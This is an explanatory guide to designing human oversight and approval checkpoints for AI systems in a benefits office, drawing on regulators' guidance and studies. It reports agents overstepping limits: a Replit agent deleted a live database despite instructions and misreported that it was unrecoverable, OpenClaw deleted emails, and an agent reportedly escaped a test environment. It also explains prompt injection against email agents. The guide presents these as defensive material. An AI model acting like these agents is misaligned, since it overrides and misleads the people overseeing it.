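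The ranges help the office choose cases only if their width varies between payslips. The office could divide each error by a score for how hard the payslip is to read, which would give clear payslips narrow ranges and blurred ones wide ranges. The system could then lower an award by itself when both ends of the range lead to nearly the same award, and send other reductions to a caseworker. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to distribute cases among several experts without training a separate model to do so.

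The guarantee depends on the assumption that the test payslips and the new ones are exchangeable, as if they all came from one shuffled pile. This assumption fails when a payroll company redesigns its payslips.

Even when the assumption holds, the 99% is an average over all payslips. If agency workers supply a tenth of them, the ranges could contain the true income for all other workers but for only 90% of agency workers, and the average would still be 99%. The office could calculate a separate range for agency workers, but with only 100 of their payslips in the test, the single largest error would determine its width. The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to reductions either, because misread payslips are much more common among them. The office would have to calibrate the ranges on a sample of reductions.

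Conformal prediction also does not measure the reviewer's accuracy. A wide range shows that the system is uncertain, but the caseworker may be no better at reading the payslip.

### A trial in breast screening

The best test of selecting cases in real work is the Swedish MASAI trial, in which an AI system decided whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

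The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the AI group. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images without them.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, followed up the women to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

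| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

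The radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers with hardly any more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening wasn't more than 20% worse on this measure.

The results show that an organisation can shift reviewers' time towards risky cases without doing worse overall. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial didn't test whether the other cases could go unreviewed. It also can't separate the effect of selecting cases from the effect of marking suspicious areas, and it used one AI product in one part of Sweden.

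The radiologists didn't simply follow the system. They had instructions to recall women whose examinations scored in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues explain that radiologists were shown the scores to make them more alert to cancer in high-risk examinations and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones. The benefits office could similarly tell caseworkers that about a third of the selected reductions are wrong.

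Selection can also make reviewers less accurate. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify 150 galaxy images, which a deferral method had selected for people to review, as smooth or not. People who saw mostly one kind were less accurate on that kind than people who saw a balanced mix. This was probably because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers, according to an exploratory analysis. If so, telling reviewers what mix to expect might help, but amateurs sorting galaxies may react differently from caseworkers.

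### Losses without a price and unequal burdens

Many people will object to putting a price on a family's missed rent. The office can avoid some of the difficulty by using the formula to find how large the loss from an error, L, must be for review to be worth its cost. For the 30 reductions a day with a 2% chance of error, that figure is about €710. The office then only has to agree on whether L is above or below it. It can ask tenants' advisers, who may know what a wrong reduction does to a household. If they think the loss is higher, the office should review those cases too, provided it has the staff.

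Under this approach, enough savings elsewhere could still outweigh the harm. If the office finds that unacceptable, it should set a fixed condition instead. For example, every reduction for a household already behind with its rent could go to a caseworker, whatever its chance of error. Review can also serve purposes that the formula leaves out. In The Business Times, Pan argues that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

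Another objection is that selection can burden one group more than others. Pesenti and colleagues tested deferral methods on chest X-rays and found that methods set to pass on about 10% of scans passed on 38–48% of those in the rarer class. These classes were medical findings, not groups of people, but a payslip reader could similarly pass on more of the payslips that were rare in its training data. If agency workers' payslips were among them, their cases would be selected more often.

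Whether review harms a household depends on what happens while its case waits. If the household's benefit is due to be reduced, it keeps its old award in the meantime, so review mostly protects it, although it may have more to repay later. A household making a new claim receives no benefit while it waits. If the office used the same selection rule to decide which new claims needed a longer check, agency workers would wait longest for their first payment.

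The office should therefore compare agency workers with other people on how often it selects their cases, how long they wait and how many errors remain after review. An overconfident system could also select too few of agency workers' cases and let too many wrong reductions through. Caseworkers need to check a random sample of unselected cases to find those errors.

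## Deciding which actions of an AI agent need approval

The review threshold works for reductions because they are all the same kind of decision. The email agent's work varies more. One message may need only a confirmation that a document has arrived, while another may require the agent to open a case file, compare two letters and explain why an award changed. The agent chooses these steps itself, so the office can't predict them for a given email. But the office can list the actions the agent's tools allow and decide which ones the agent may take without approval.

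### Why the office has to look at actions

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a user who asks an agent for help baking a chocolate cake. The agent works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. A user who approved "help with a cake" would have little idea whether they had agreed to a purchase, or whether it was flour for €3 or a mixer for €300. A person therefore has to approve an action together with its parameters, such as the recipient, the amount or the number of records. In the benefits office, the same email tool could be used to send a claimant a confirmation or to send a stranger the claimant's income.

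Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. An agent may open a case file, summarise it and send a message. A rule applied to each step separately would allow all three, even though together they can disclose a household's finances. Limits on the size of a payment have the same weakness, because an agent can make ten payments that are each just under the limit.

Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. IMDA describes an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰).

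A new tool can change an agent's risks even if the model stays the same. Suppose the provider connects the email agent to the payment calendar so that it can tell claimants when their money will arrive. If the connection also lets the agent change dates, an agent that could previously only write messages can now delay a payment that someone needs for rent. The office should therefore review its list whenever the agent gets a new tool, permission or set of instructions, and the software should refuse any new action until someone has assessed it. IMDA recommends refusal as the default for actions without an approval policy, and also for times when the human supervisor is unreachable.

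### A procedure for sorting actions

The office's administrator starts from the inventory and writes down every action each tool allows. An action gets two rows if a change in its parameters would change the harm it could do. For each row, the office asks:

- Can anyone undo the action and its consequences?
- Does it reach anyone outside the organisation?
- How much money, or what else of value, could one mistake cost?
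- How sensitive are the data it uses or reveals?

The office then gives the action one of four marks. The agent may always take a free action alone, because it is easy to undo, stays inside the office and involves little money and no confidential data. A conditional action may go ahead if the software can confirm something specific, such as the recipient's address. An action needs approval if a mistake would be costly or permanent and only a person can judge whether the action is right. The office forbids an action if the function doesn't need it, or if its errors would be serious and a reviewer couldn't see them. To forbid an action, the office removes the permission, since the agent might not follow an instruction.

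The worst of the four answers should count most, for the same reason that total risk scores were misleading. The office then asks whether a condition would improve that answer. For example, nobody can recall an email, but an email with fixed wording that can go only to the sender's registered address can do little harm.

The table shows the marks for the email agent, including two actions that the office has already ruled out.

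| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Leaves the office? | Value at stake | Data | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the published benefit rules | Nothing to undo | No | None | Public | Free |
| Open a case file | No, once the agent has used the contents | No | Low by itself | Confidential | Conditional: only the verified sender's file |
| Save the exchange to the file | Yes | No | Low | Confidential | Conditional: only the verified sender's file |
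| Confirm that a document has arrived | No | Yes | Low | Hardly any | Conditional: fixed wording, registered address |
| Send a reply about someone's circumstances | No | Yes | Up to several months' benefit | Confidential | Approval required |
| Send a document from the file | No | Yes | Depends on the document | Confidential | Approval required |
| Forward or delete email | Not reliably | Forwarding does | Could include a missed deadline | Confidential | Forbidden |
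| Change bank details | Only until the next payment | No | A month's benefit or more | Confidential | Forbidden |

Ordinary software should check the conditions, because a program can compare two email addresses and get the same answer every time. A condition such as "send only harmless replies" would depend on the agent's own judgement, which the office is trying to limit.

After marking single actions, the office looks at sequences and totals. It decides that once the agent has opened a case file, everything it sends during the rest of that task needs approval. The office also allows one automatic reply per incoming email and 300 a day (an invented limit). If the agent reaches the daily limit, automatic replies stop until somebody has looked into it. IMDA uses the term "runtime controls" for restrictions that work while the agent is running, such as limits on how often it can use a tool.

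Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, limits a whole sequence of actions in this way. IMDA describes the company's payroll agent, which calculates salaries and checks expense claims every month. Before each run, the human resources director specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may transfer to the bank in total. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. The director makes one decision a month about the total instead of approving each salary. If the agent added a zero to a salary, that could push the total over the limit.

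A deployer may find that few of its agent's actions need approval. At Dayos, the software company that scored its IT tickets before handing them to an agent, the agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%. An organisation with riskier work would get a different split.

### What two deployers left off their lists

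In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which included records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to.

Lemkin had given an instruction that should have prevented this, but it existed only as text in a chat, and the agent still had permission to delete live data. A list of the agent's actions would have needed to specify which database each command affected, because a mistake in a test copy takes a few minutes to fix, while one in the live version can destroy a business's records. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, commands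 run on the development database can do little harm, and the customer can forbid the agent from running commands on the live one.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had begun deleting her emails without her approval. She had asked it to suggest emails to delete or archive, and told it to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent lost her instruction while shortening its record of the conversation. She couldn't stop the deletions from her phone and had to run to her computer.

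An agent that only suggests deletions needs permission to read email but not to delete it, so the list should have forbidden deletion, or at least put it behind an approval step that the agent couldn't skip. The list should also have included a way for the owner to stop the agent from wherever they were likely to be. IMDA's later advice on OpenClaw addresses the first problem by recommending that the system itself enforce human approval where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards that exist only in its instructions.

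Both were individuals trying out new software, and an organisation would probably have had better backups. But the benefits office could make the same mistake if it wrote "always ask before sending" in the agent's instructions and left the agent able to send without approval.

### Singapore's checkpoints

IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, and suggests four kinds:

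- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in health care or law, or doing something that may create liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- limits set by the user, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

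The first two overlap with the sorting procedure. Unusual behaviour is a useful addition because an action can be acceptable in general but suspicious in a particular case. The email agent may open a verified sender's file, but if it opens the same file 40 times in an hour, something is probably wrong. An administrator can't list every such case in advance, so the software has to compare the agent's behaviour with its normal pattern and ask for approval when the two differ.

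If the office applied the second kind literally, a caseworker would have to review all 250 of its daily replies, because nobody can recall a reply once it is sent. IMDA's list only gives examples of what checkpoints can include, so a deployer still has to decide which irreversible actions matter enough to need approval.

IMDA also says an approval request should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs. A simple yes or no is enough for access to a database, but for a complicated task it may be more productive to let the approver edit the agent's plan before the work starts. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason for approving or rejecting them. The benefits office already plans to ask for one for every suspension.

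If an agent misunderstands a task, the short summary it writes for the approval request may contain the same mistake. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it does. The office should therefore have the software copy the recipient, the attachments and the full text directly from the action waiting for approval. The agent's explanation can appear below them.

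### Approval triggers for banks

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published its final guidance on AI for banks and other financial firms on 15 October 2026. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, its main advice on agents is that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. The Reuters report also mentions a series of incidents that had worried policymakers, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent left a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

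A trigger is a condition that the firm writes down before the agent starts work. For example, a bank might require approval for any payment above €1,000 (an invented figure) to a new recipient. The FSB ties the intensity of oversight to the use's importance and risk, and to the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

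Much of this was already in the FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which named the same five factors. The draft also proposed human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above certain thresholds, as Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported. In the final version, the FSB strengthened the advice on agents by emphasising more intensive oversight for higher-risk uses and telling firms to set their own triggers. It attributed the changes to comments on the draft, growing interest in agents among financial firms, and the distinct risks agents bring.

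The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that firms could consider adapting their human resources controls to agents and treating them as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager who has seen a new employee handle small payments well can reasonably let them handle larger ones. But an agent with the same record may fail at something a person would find easy, so its success with one kind of action is weak evidence that it can be trusted with another. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the FSB expects agents' actions and capabilities to change over time, especially when they receive new tools or prompts.

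The FSB's draft asks firms to set triggers, such as a payment limit, but leaves each firm to choose its own. A single payment limit for all firms would work badly, because one that suited a large bank could let a small lender's agent lose more than the lender could afford. A general principle with no number would be easy to satisfy on paper, whereas supervisors can inspect the specific triggers a firm has chosen. Banks and other firms had six weeks to comment on the draft, and the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists responses from the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks, among others.

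The guidance isn't binding, because the FSB's decisions create no legal obligations. The draft described the practices as a menu and allowed smaller firms, or those with less risky uses, to apply only the relevant ones. A benefits office can borrow the idea of a written trigger even though it isn't a financial institution. Its trigger would be any outgoing message that draws on a case file.

### Prompt injection

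Some actions need approval because the agent may make a mistake, and others because somebody may be trying to control it. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts instructions into text that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or an attached document. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the outsider's text as words, and it cannot reliably distinguish the words it should obey from the rest. The person who pastes or forwards the text may not know that it contains instructions.

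An agent that reads email is especially exposed because anyone can write to it. In June 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have caused it to disclose internal information in response to a single email, without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

Meta's security researchers proposed a rule for such agents in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". They consider three properties:

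- the agent processes input that its owner can't trust;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. An attacker generally needs all three for the most serious kind of attack, which involves getting instructions to the agent, reaching something valuable and doing something with it. If a task needs all three, the agent should work only under supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a way to manage the danger until researchers learn to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

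The benefits office's email agent has all three properties. It reads messages from strangers, opens case files and sends replies. Verifying the sender doesn't remove the first property, since a genuine claimant may forward a letter that somebody else wrote. Limiting the agent to the sender's own file reduces the possible damage, but that file is still private.

The office doesn't have the staff time to approve every reply. It could instead remove the first property by having staff read each message before the agent does. According to IMDA, Stability Solutions, a company in the US and Singapore, does this for an agent that answers the public's questions about its products. The company also gives the agent specially selected data, and expects to drop the vetting as the agent becomes more reliable. For the benefits office, vetting 250 emails would take about as long as answering the easy ones.

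A cheaper solution is to split the function into two tasks that run separately:

| Arrangement | Reads untrusted text | Has access to private files | Can change things or send messages | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent as delivered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
| Confirmation task | Yes | No | Yes, one standard message | Can run alone |
| Drafting task | Yes | Yes | No | Can draft alone; a caseworker sends the reply |

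In the confirmation task, the agent reads the email and picks a standard text. An ordinary program then sends that text to the registered address and saves a copy. In the drafting task, the agent can open the verified sender's file and write a reply, but it has no tool for sending one. It also can't browse the web, because a request to an outside website, like an email, can carry information out of the office.

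The split fits the level the office had already chosen, under which replies about someone's circumstances wait for a caseworker's approval. It also makes the condition easier to enforce, because any reply written with access to the file now waits for approval. Under the earlier plan, the agent could have sent routine replies after opening the file, and the office would have relied on the software to distinguish them from sensitive ones.

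### What the rule doesn't cover

The Rule of Two is meant to prevent prompt injection, and Meta warns that following it doesn't protect against other problems, such as ordinary mistakes and excessive permissions. Lemkin's coding agent deleted a database without receiving a hostile email, and it had only two of the three properties, access to sensitive systems and the ability to change things.

Two properties can also be enough for a less serious attack. An outsider could try to make the confirmation task acknowledge a document that never arrived, and a claimant who relied on the message might miss a deadline. The office can reduce this risk by having the program check for an attachment before it sends anything. The drafting task can't send a claimant's data to a stranger, but hidden instructions could still put a false statement into a draft.

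The rule depends on someone's judgement of what counts as sensitive or untrusted. If the agent saves incoming emails in the benefits register, another agent may later read text from outsiders there. Staff might still consider the register trustworthy because only the office can write to it. To find such routes, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data can move through a system.

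The rule calls for supervision when an agent has all three properties, but a supervisor may not notice the attack. A caseworker reading a draft would probably question a sentence about somebody else's income, but is less likely to notice one wrong date. This is another reason to deny the agent access to other people's files, whoever approves the reply.

### What commercial agents pause for

Developers of coding agents have had to decide which actions should interrupt their users. Tencent's CodeBuddy can plan, write, test and deploy software. IMDA's account of it gives the default for each kind of action:

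| Action | Default | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and lists of files | No approval | – |
| Edit files | Approval | The current session |
| Run a command on the computer | Approval | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the internet | Approval | Not specified |
| Use an outside tool | Allow, ask or deny, by rule | A newly connected tool also needs a check on first use |

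Users and organisations can loosen CodeBuddy's defaults for a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site, or tighten them for one with access to passwords or live systems. The software also explains complicated commands in plain language and points out their side effects. It requires approval again for a suspicious-looking command, even if the user has already approved that type.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes similar defaults. The agent can read files without permission but needs approval to edit them or run most commands. Agents for the general public ask for approval before other kinds of actions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said the agent would ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as making a purchase. The user had to keep watching during some tasks, such as sending email. OpenAI had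 also trained the agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

These defaults resemble the four marks, but they suit the products' typical users. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of an edited file, but the benefits office can't take back a letter once a claimant has read it. The office also shouldn't copy the default of allowing an agent to read files without approval, because its files contain other people's private information.

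How long an approval lasts deserves as much attention as whether to grant it. Someone who permanently approves a command moves it from "approval required" to "free" with one click, probably while thinking about something else. In the benefits office, a caseworker should be able to approve only the message in front of them, and whoever maintains the list should decide whether to change the mark for a whole type of message.

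### How often users say yes

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 93% of the proposed actions were fine, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But someone who approves more than nine in ten requests has little reason to expect a problem with the next one, and the experiments on rare errors suggest that they will miss more of the bad ones. This is approval fatigue (IMDA calls it alert fatigue), in which people get so many requests that they stop examining them.

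Many users stop answering approval prompts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent as it works. This may work for programmers, who can see a program fail and restore an earlier version, but a caseworker can't take back a reply that the email agent has already sent.

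A developer can also reduce the number of prompts by limiting what the agent can damage. Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, where it could reach only approved files and websites, cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Another option is to have a second model check each action. Anthropic built such a check for Claude Code, but in its tests the check missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is better than no check for someone who would otherwise turn the prompts off, but too weak for an action that could cost a household its rent money. All these figures come from Anthropic and concern software development.

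### Fewer approvals or one for every step

Approving every step lets the reviewer stop a task before a small error spreads, even if the office didn't predict which actions would be dangerous. It also makes sense for an agent that nobody has used before, when the office's list is still mostly guesswork.

The reviewer sees many steps but little of their combined effect. Suppose the email agent takes six steps for each of its 250 daily emails. Reviewing those 1,500 requests at 30 seconds each would take 12.5 hours a day. The office has only 6.5 of its 20 hours left, because suspensions, new claims and the riskier half of the reductions already take 13.5. If five emails a day lead to a harmful mistake, and each mistake is visible at one step, the reviewer would have to find five bad requests among 1,500, or one in 300. Most of the others would be requests to open a file that the agent obviously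 needs.

Now suppose that 60 of the 250 emails need a reply about someone's circumstances and that all five mistakes end up in those replies. A caseworker who reads only the 60 drafts, at three minutes each, spends three hours and finds a mistake in one of every 12. They also see the claimant's question, the relevant part of the file and the proposed answer together, which they need to judge whether the answer is right. (These figures are invented.)

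Fewer approvals look better in this comparison because of the assumption that no serious mistake happens in the other 190 emails. The office has some reason to assume this, since those replies use fixed wording and the agent can't open a case file while handling them. Without those restrictions, reducing the number of approvals would only have left part of the work unchecked. A deployer that can't restrict the actions it leaves unapproved should require more approvals or use the agent for less.

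A second choice is whether to approve the plan at the start or the action at the end. Editing a plan can keep an agent from spending an hour on the wrong task. But the agent may depart from the plan or carry it out badly, so approving a plan shouldn't count as approving a payment or message that results from it. The email agent's tasks are short, and its plan would nearly always be to read the file and answer the question. The office therefore skips plan approval and has the caseworker approve only the reply, just before it is sent, when the caseworker can still correct it.

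## Testing, recording and revising the arrangement

The benefits office has assumed that caseworkers catch 70% of the wrong reductions they review, but nobody has measured this. The caseworkers' experience with housing benefit isn't enough evidence for that figure. Kate Jones, who heads a group of UK regulators called the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, has warned that someone who can do a task may not be able to supervise an AI system doing it, Mondaq's *AI Governance* reports. The office therefore tests its reviewers before launch, as it tested the system.

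### Planting known errors

To measure the detection rate, the office plants known errors among correct cases and counts how many the caseworkers correct. It uses the system's own mistakes, since made-up ones may be easier to spot. To find them, it runs the system on old files and has two caseworkers work out the right award for each file without seeing the system's answer. The office then picks 143 proposed reductions, 50 of them wrong, to match the error rate of about 35% that it expects among reductions that reach a caseworker. (The test and its results are invented.)

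Ten other caseworkers review these cases at their own desks on normal working days, with the usual 12 minutes for each and phone calls in between. They would probably do better in a quiet room without a queue than they will after launch. An error counts as caught only if the caseworker changes the award, because just noticing a mistake doesn't help the household.

The caseworkers catch 35 of the 50 errors, or 70%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 56% to 81%. It may still be too narrow, because it assumes that the 50 results are independent, but one tired caseworker might account for half the misses. The caseworkers also wrongly change two of the 93 correct reductions, close to the 2% that the office had assumed.

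The office should plan for the lower end of the range until it knows more. If caseworkers catch 56% of the errors rather than 70%, nearly five wrong reductions a day get past them instead of about three, which adds some 370 a year. Sending them more cases would help little. The lower detection rate raises the review threshold from 3.5% to 4.4%, so the office would still select the same half of the reductions.

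Caseworkers caught 26 of 30 misread totals but only 9 of 20 totals that wrongly included a bonus, so the office asks the provider to list every bonus beside the payslip, then repeats the test with new cases. Until the retest is done, a second caseworker rereads the five largest cuts to awards each day, which takes an hour. If caseworkers do no better in the retest, the office should stop the system from lowering awards when a payslip includes a bonus and have caseworkers calculate those awards themselves.

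A larger test would also narrow the interval. If caseworkers caught 140 of 200 errors, the rate would still be 70%, but the interval would run from about 63% to 76%.

New claims are harder to test because only about 3% of their income figures are wrong. A realistic test with 50 errors would need almost 1,700 payslips and more than 80 hours. Leaving out most of the correct payslips would shorten the test but overstate how many errors caseworkers find, because people find more errors when errors are common. Instead, the office can plant one wrong figure in the live queue each working day after launch and collect 50 results in ten weeks. The software must keep the planted figures out of real awards. The office should tell caseworkers that it plants errors, but not when.

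### What to watch in operation

After launch, the easiest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers reject or change. IMDA added it to its framework for AI agents in version 1.5, published in May 2026, which recommends monitoring override rates and response times to guard against automation bias. IMDA also advises organisations to audit human oversight regularly, since oversight may become less effective over time.

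In the office's test, caseworkers changed 37 of the 143 reductions, an override rate of 26%. Suppose the rate falls to 13% within six months of launch. The table shows two possible explanations.

| Situation | Share of reviewed reductions that are wrong | Detection rate | Override rate | Wrong reductions that get past review each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 35% | 70% | 26% | 3.2 |
| The system has improved | 16% | 70% | 13% | 1.4 |
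| Caseworkers pay less attention | 35% | 33% | 13% | 7.0 |

The override rate can fall because the system has improved or because reviewers have become less attentive, and five times as many errors get through in the second case. To find out which has happened, the office can plant errors again or have a second caseworker recalculate a random sample of accepted reductions. Similarly, a rising rate may mean that the payslips have become harder to read or that caseworkers have stopped trusting a system that is still usually right.

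Response times can reveal reviews that were too quick to be genuine, such as a caseworker confirming a suspension in 40 seconds when a proper check takes 30 minutes. But an experienced caseworker may settle an obvious case quickly, and a file may stay open for an hour because the reviewer is at lunch. If the office sets a minimum time, staff can meet it by waiting. The office would learn more by logging whether they opened evidence such as the payslip before deciding.

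The number of errors found later depends on how hard people look for them. If the office halves its weekly sample, it will find about half as many errors and may think the system has improved. It should therefore report errors as a share of randomly sampled cases and count errors found by accident separately. Recent months will also tend to look better than they were, because some errors, such as overpayments, can take months to be discovered.

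Complaints and appeals leave out households that don't object, which may suffer more errors than the rest. A clearer notice can double the number of objections even if the system performs as before. The office should also look at the share of objections that succeed, but a high share may only mean that people with weaker cases didn't object.

### Examples from UK financial firms

On 19 October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It draws on the FCA's supervision of firms, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, which includes a programme called AI Live Testing. The publication contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), a summary by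 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The FCA found that firms using AI safely generally define their human oversight and escalation triggers clearly. An escalation trigger is a condition under which staff must pass a problem to someone with more authority. The benefits office could require a caseworker who finds three wrong reductions from the same payroll company in one day to alert the manager responsible. That manager can halt reductions based on the company's payslips.

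The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes one firm that set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment, and another that kept a live list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable. The second firm's chatbot used the list to flag people who might need a human adviser. The benefits office could keep a similar list for its chat window, so that anyone who mentions an eviction or a stay in hospital gets a caseworker's phone number. Somebody would have to update the list as staff learned of signs it had missed.

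The FCA's warnings about human review resemble Green's. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) mentions false comfort and box-ticking among them. A firm that relies too much on human intervention should consider changing the AI model or how it uses the model, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). This supports the benefits office's plan to have the software list bonuses instead of merely telling caseworkers to be more careful.

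Some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that other firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in documentation and made those uses harder to audit.

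The FCA leaves each firm to decide what is proportionate, so its examples don't show how much oversight is enough. They also come from financial services, where dissatisfied customers can often switch firms. Because benefits claimants have no other office to use, the benefits office has even more reason to look for errors without waiting for complaints.

### The record an auditor should find

The office keeps one record for each function so that an auditor can learn what the function does, in what context, and what evidence the office had about the system and its reviewers. The record also gives the oversight level, the reasons for choosing it, the owner and the conditions under which the office will reconsider.

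Each piece of evidence needs a date, a sample size and the version of the system tested. "Accuracy 97%" is of little use to an auditor who can't tell whether the figure refers to payslips or reductions, or whether the provider has since replaced the model. The reasons should cover the alternatives the office rejected and the errors it knowingly accepted. Otherwise, a later manager may mistake an accepted risk for one the office missed, or repeat an argument the office has already settled.

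The owner should be a named person who can tighten the oversight or switch the function off without anyone's approval. According to Mondaq's account of the guidance, the FCA will expect a firm to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using them. These can be different people. In the benefits office, a team leader might monitor the figures for reductions while the director is accountable for the decision to automate them.

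The record is one part of a larger set of documents. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board expects firms to manage AI risks through inventories, approvals and documentation covering a system's whole life, according to the summary in Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*. The benefits office already has the inventory and keeps logs of individual decisions. An auditor can test whether the documents fit together by picking one reduction from six months earlier. The auditor should be able to find out which version of the system proposed it, why it did or didn't go to a caseworker, what the caseworker saw, and whether the award changed.

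When the office revises a record, it keeps the old version so that an auditor looking into a wrong reduction from March can see the rules that applied then.

### Events that reopen the decision

The evidence in a record applies to one system, used by certain staff on certain kinds of cases. When any of these changes, the office has to check whether the evidence still holds. The Paypers reports that the FCA found that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework added advice on managing changes, because a small change can have a large effect, especially in a complex system.

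| Event | What may no longer be true | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Error rates; the kinds of error caseworkers expect | Reruns the 1,000 test payslips, then tests reviewers on the new errors |
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | The list of possible actions and their marks | Blocks the new action until someone has assessed it |
| New staff review cases, or new groups of people claim | Detection rates; error rates by group | Tests the new reviewers, or samples the new group's cases |
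| The incoming documents change | Error rates; the accuracy of confidence figures | Sends the affected documents to caseworkers and tests again |
| An error harms someone, or nearly does | The ratings for severity and likelihood | Traces the cause and looks for similar cases |
| The law or the provider's instructions change | The minimum level of oversight | Checks each affected function against the new text |

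The office can rerun the payslip test overnight because it already has the correct figures, but it needs to know when the provider has changed something. Mondaq reports that the FCA recommends considering stronger contractual rights to be notified of model updates. The reviewers also need a new test, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes, because caseworkers who have learned to spot misread totals may overlook new errors, such as adding the wrong lines together.

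Near-misses belong on the list because they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. According to The Paypers, the FCA wants firms' incident reporting to cover near-misses as well as significant AI failures. If a caseworker happens to notice that the system is about to propose 60 unfounded suspensions, the office should investigate as it would if the households had lost their money.

Changes such as drift build up gradually, so the office needs a threshold for acting. Each month it checks 80 randomly chosen reductions that took effect without review, and it reopens the decision if five or more are wrong. It expects an error rate of about 2%, at which five or more errors would occur by chance in only about 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 8%, the office has a 78% chance of detecting it that month. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

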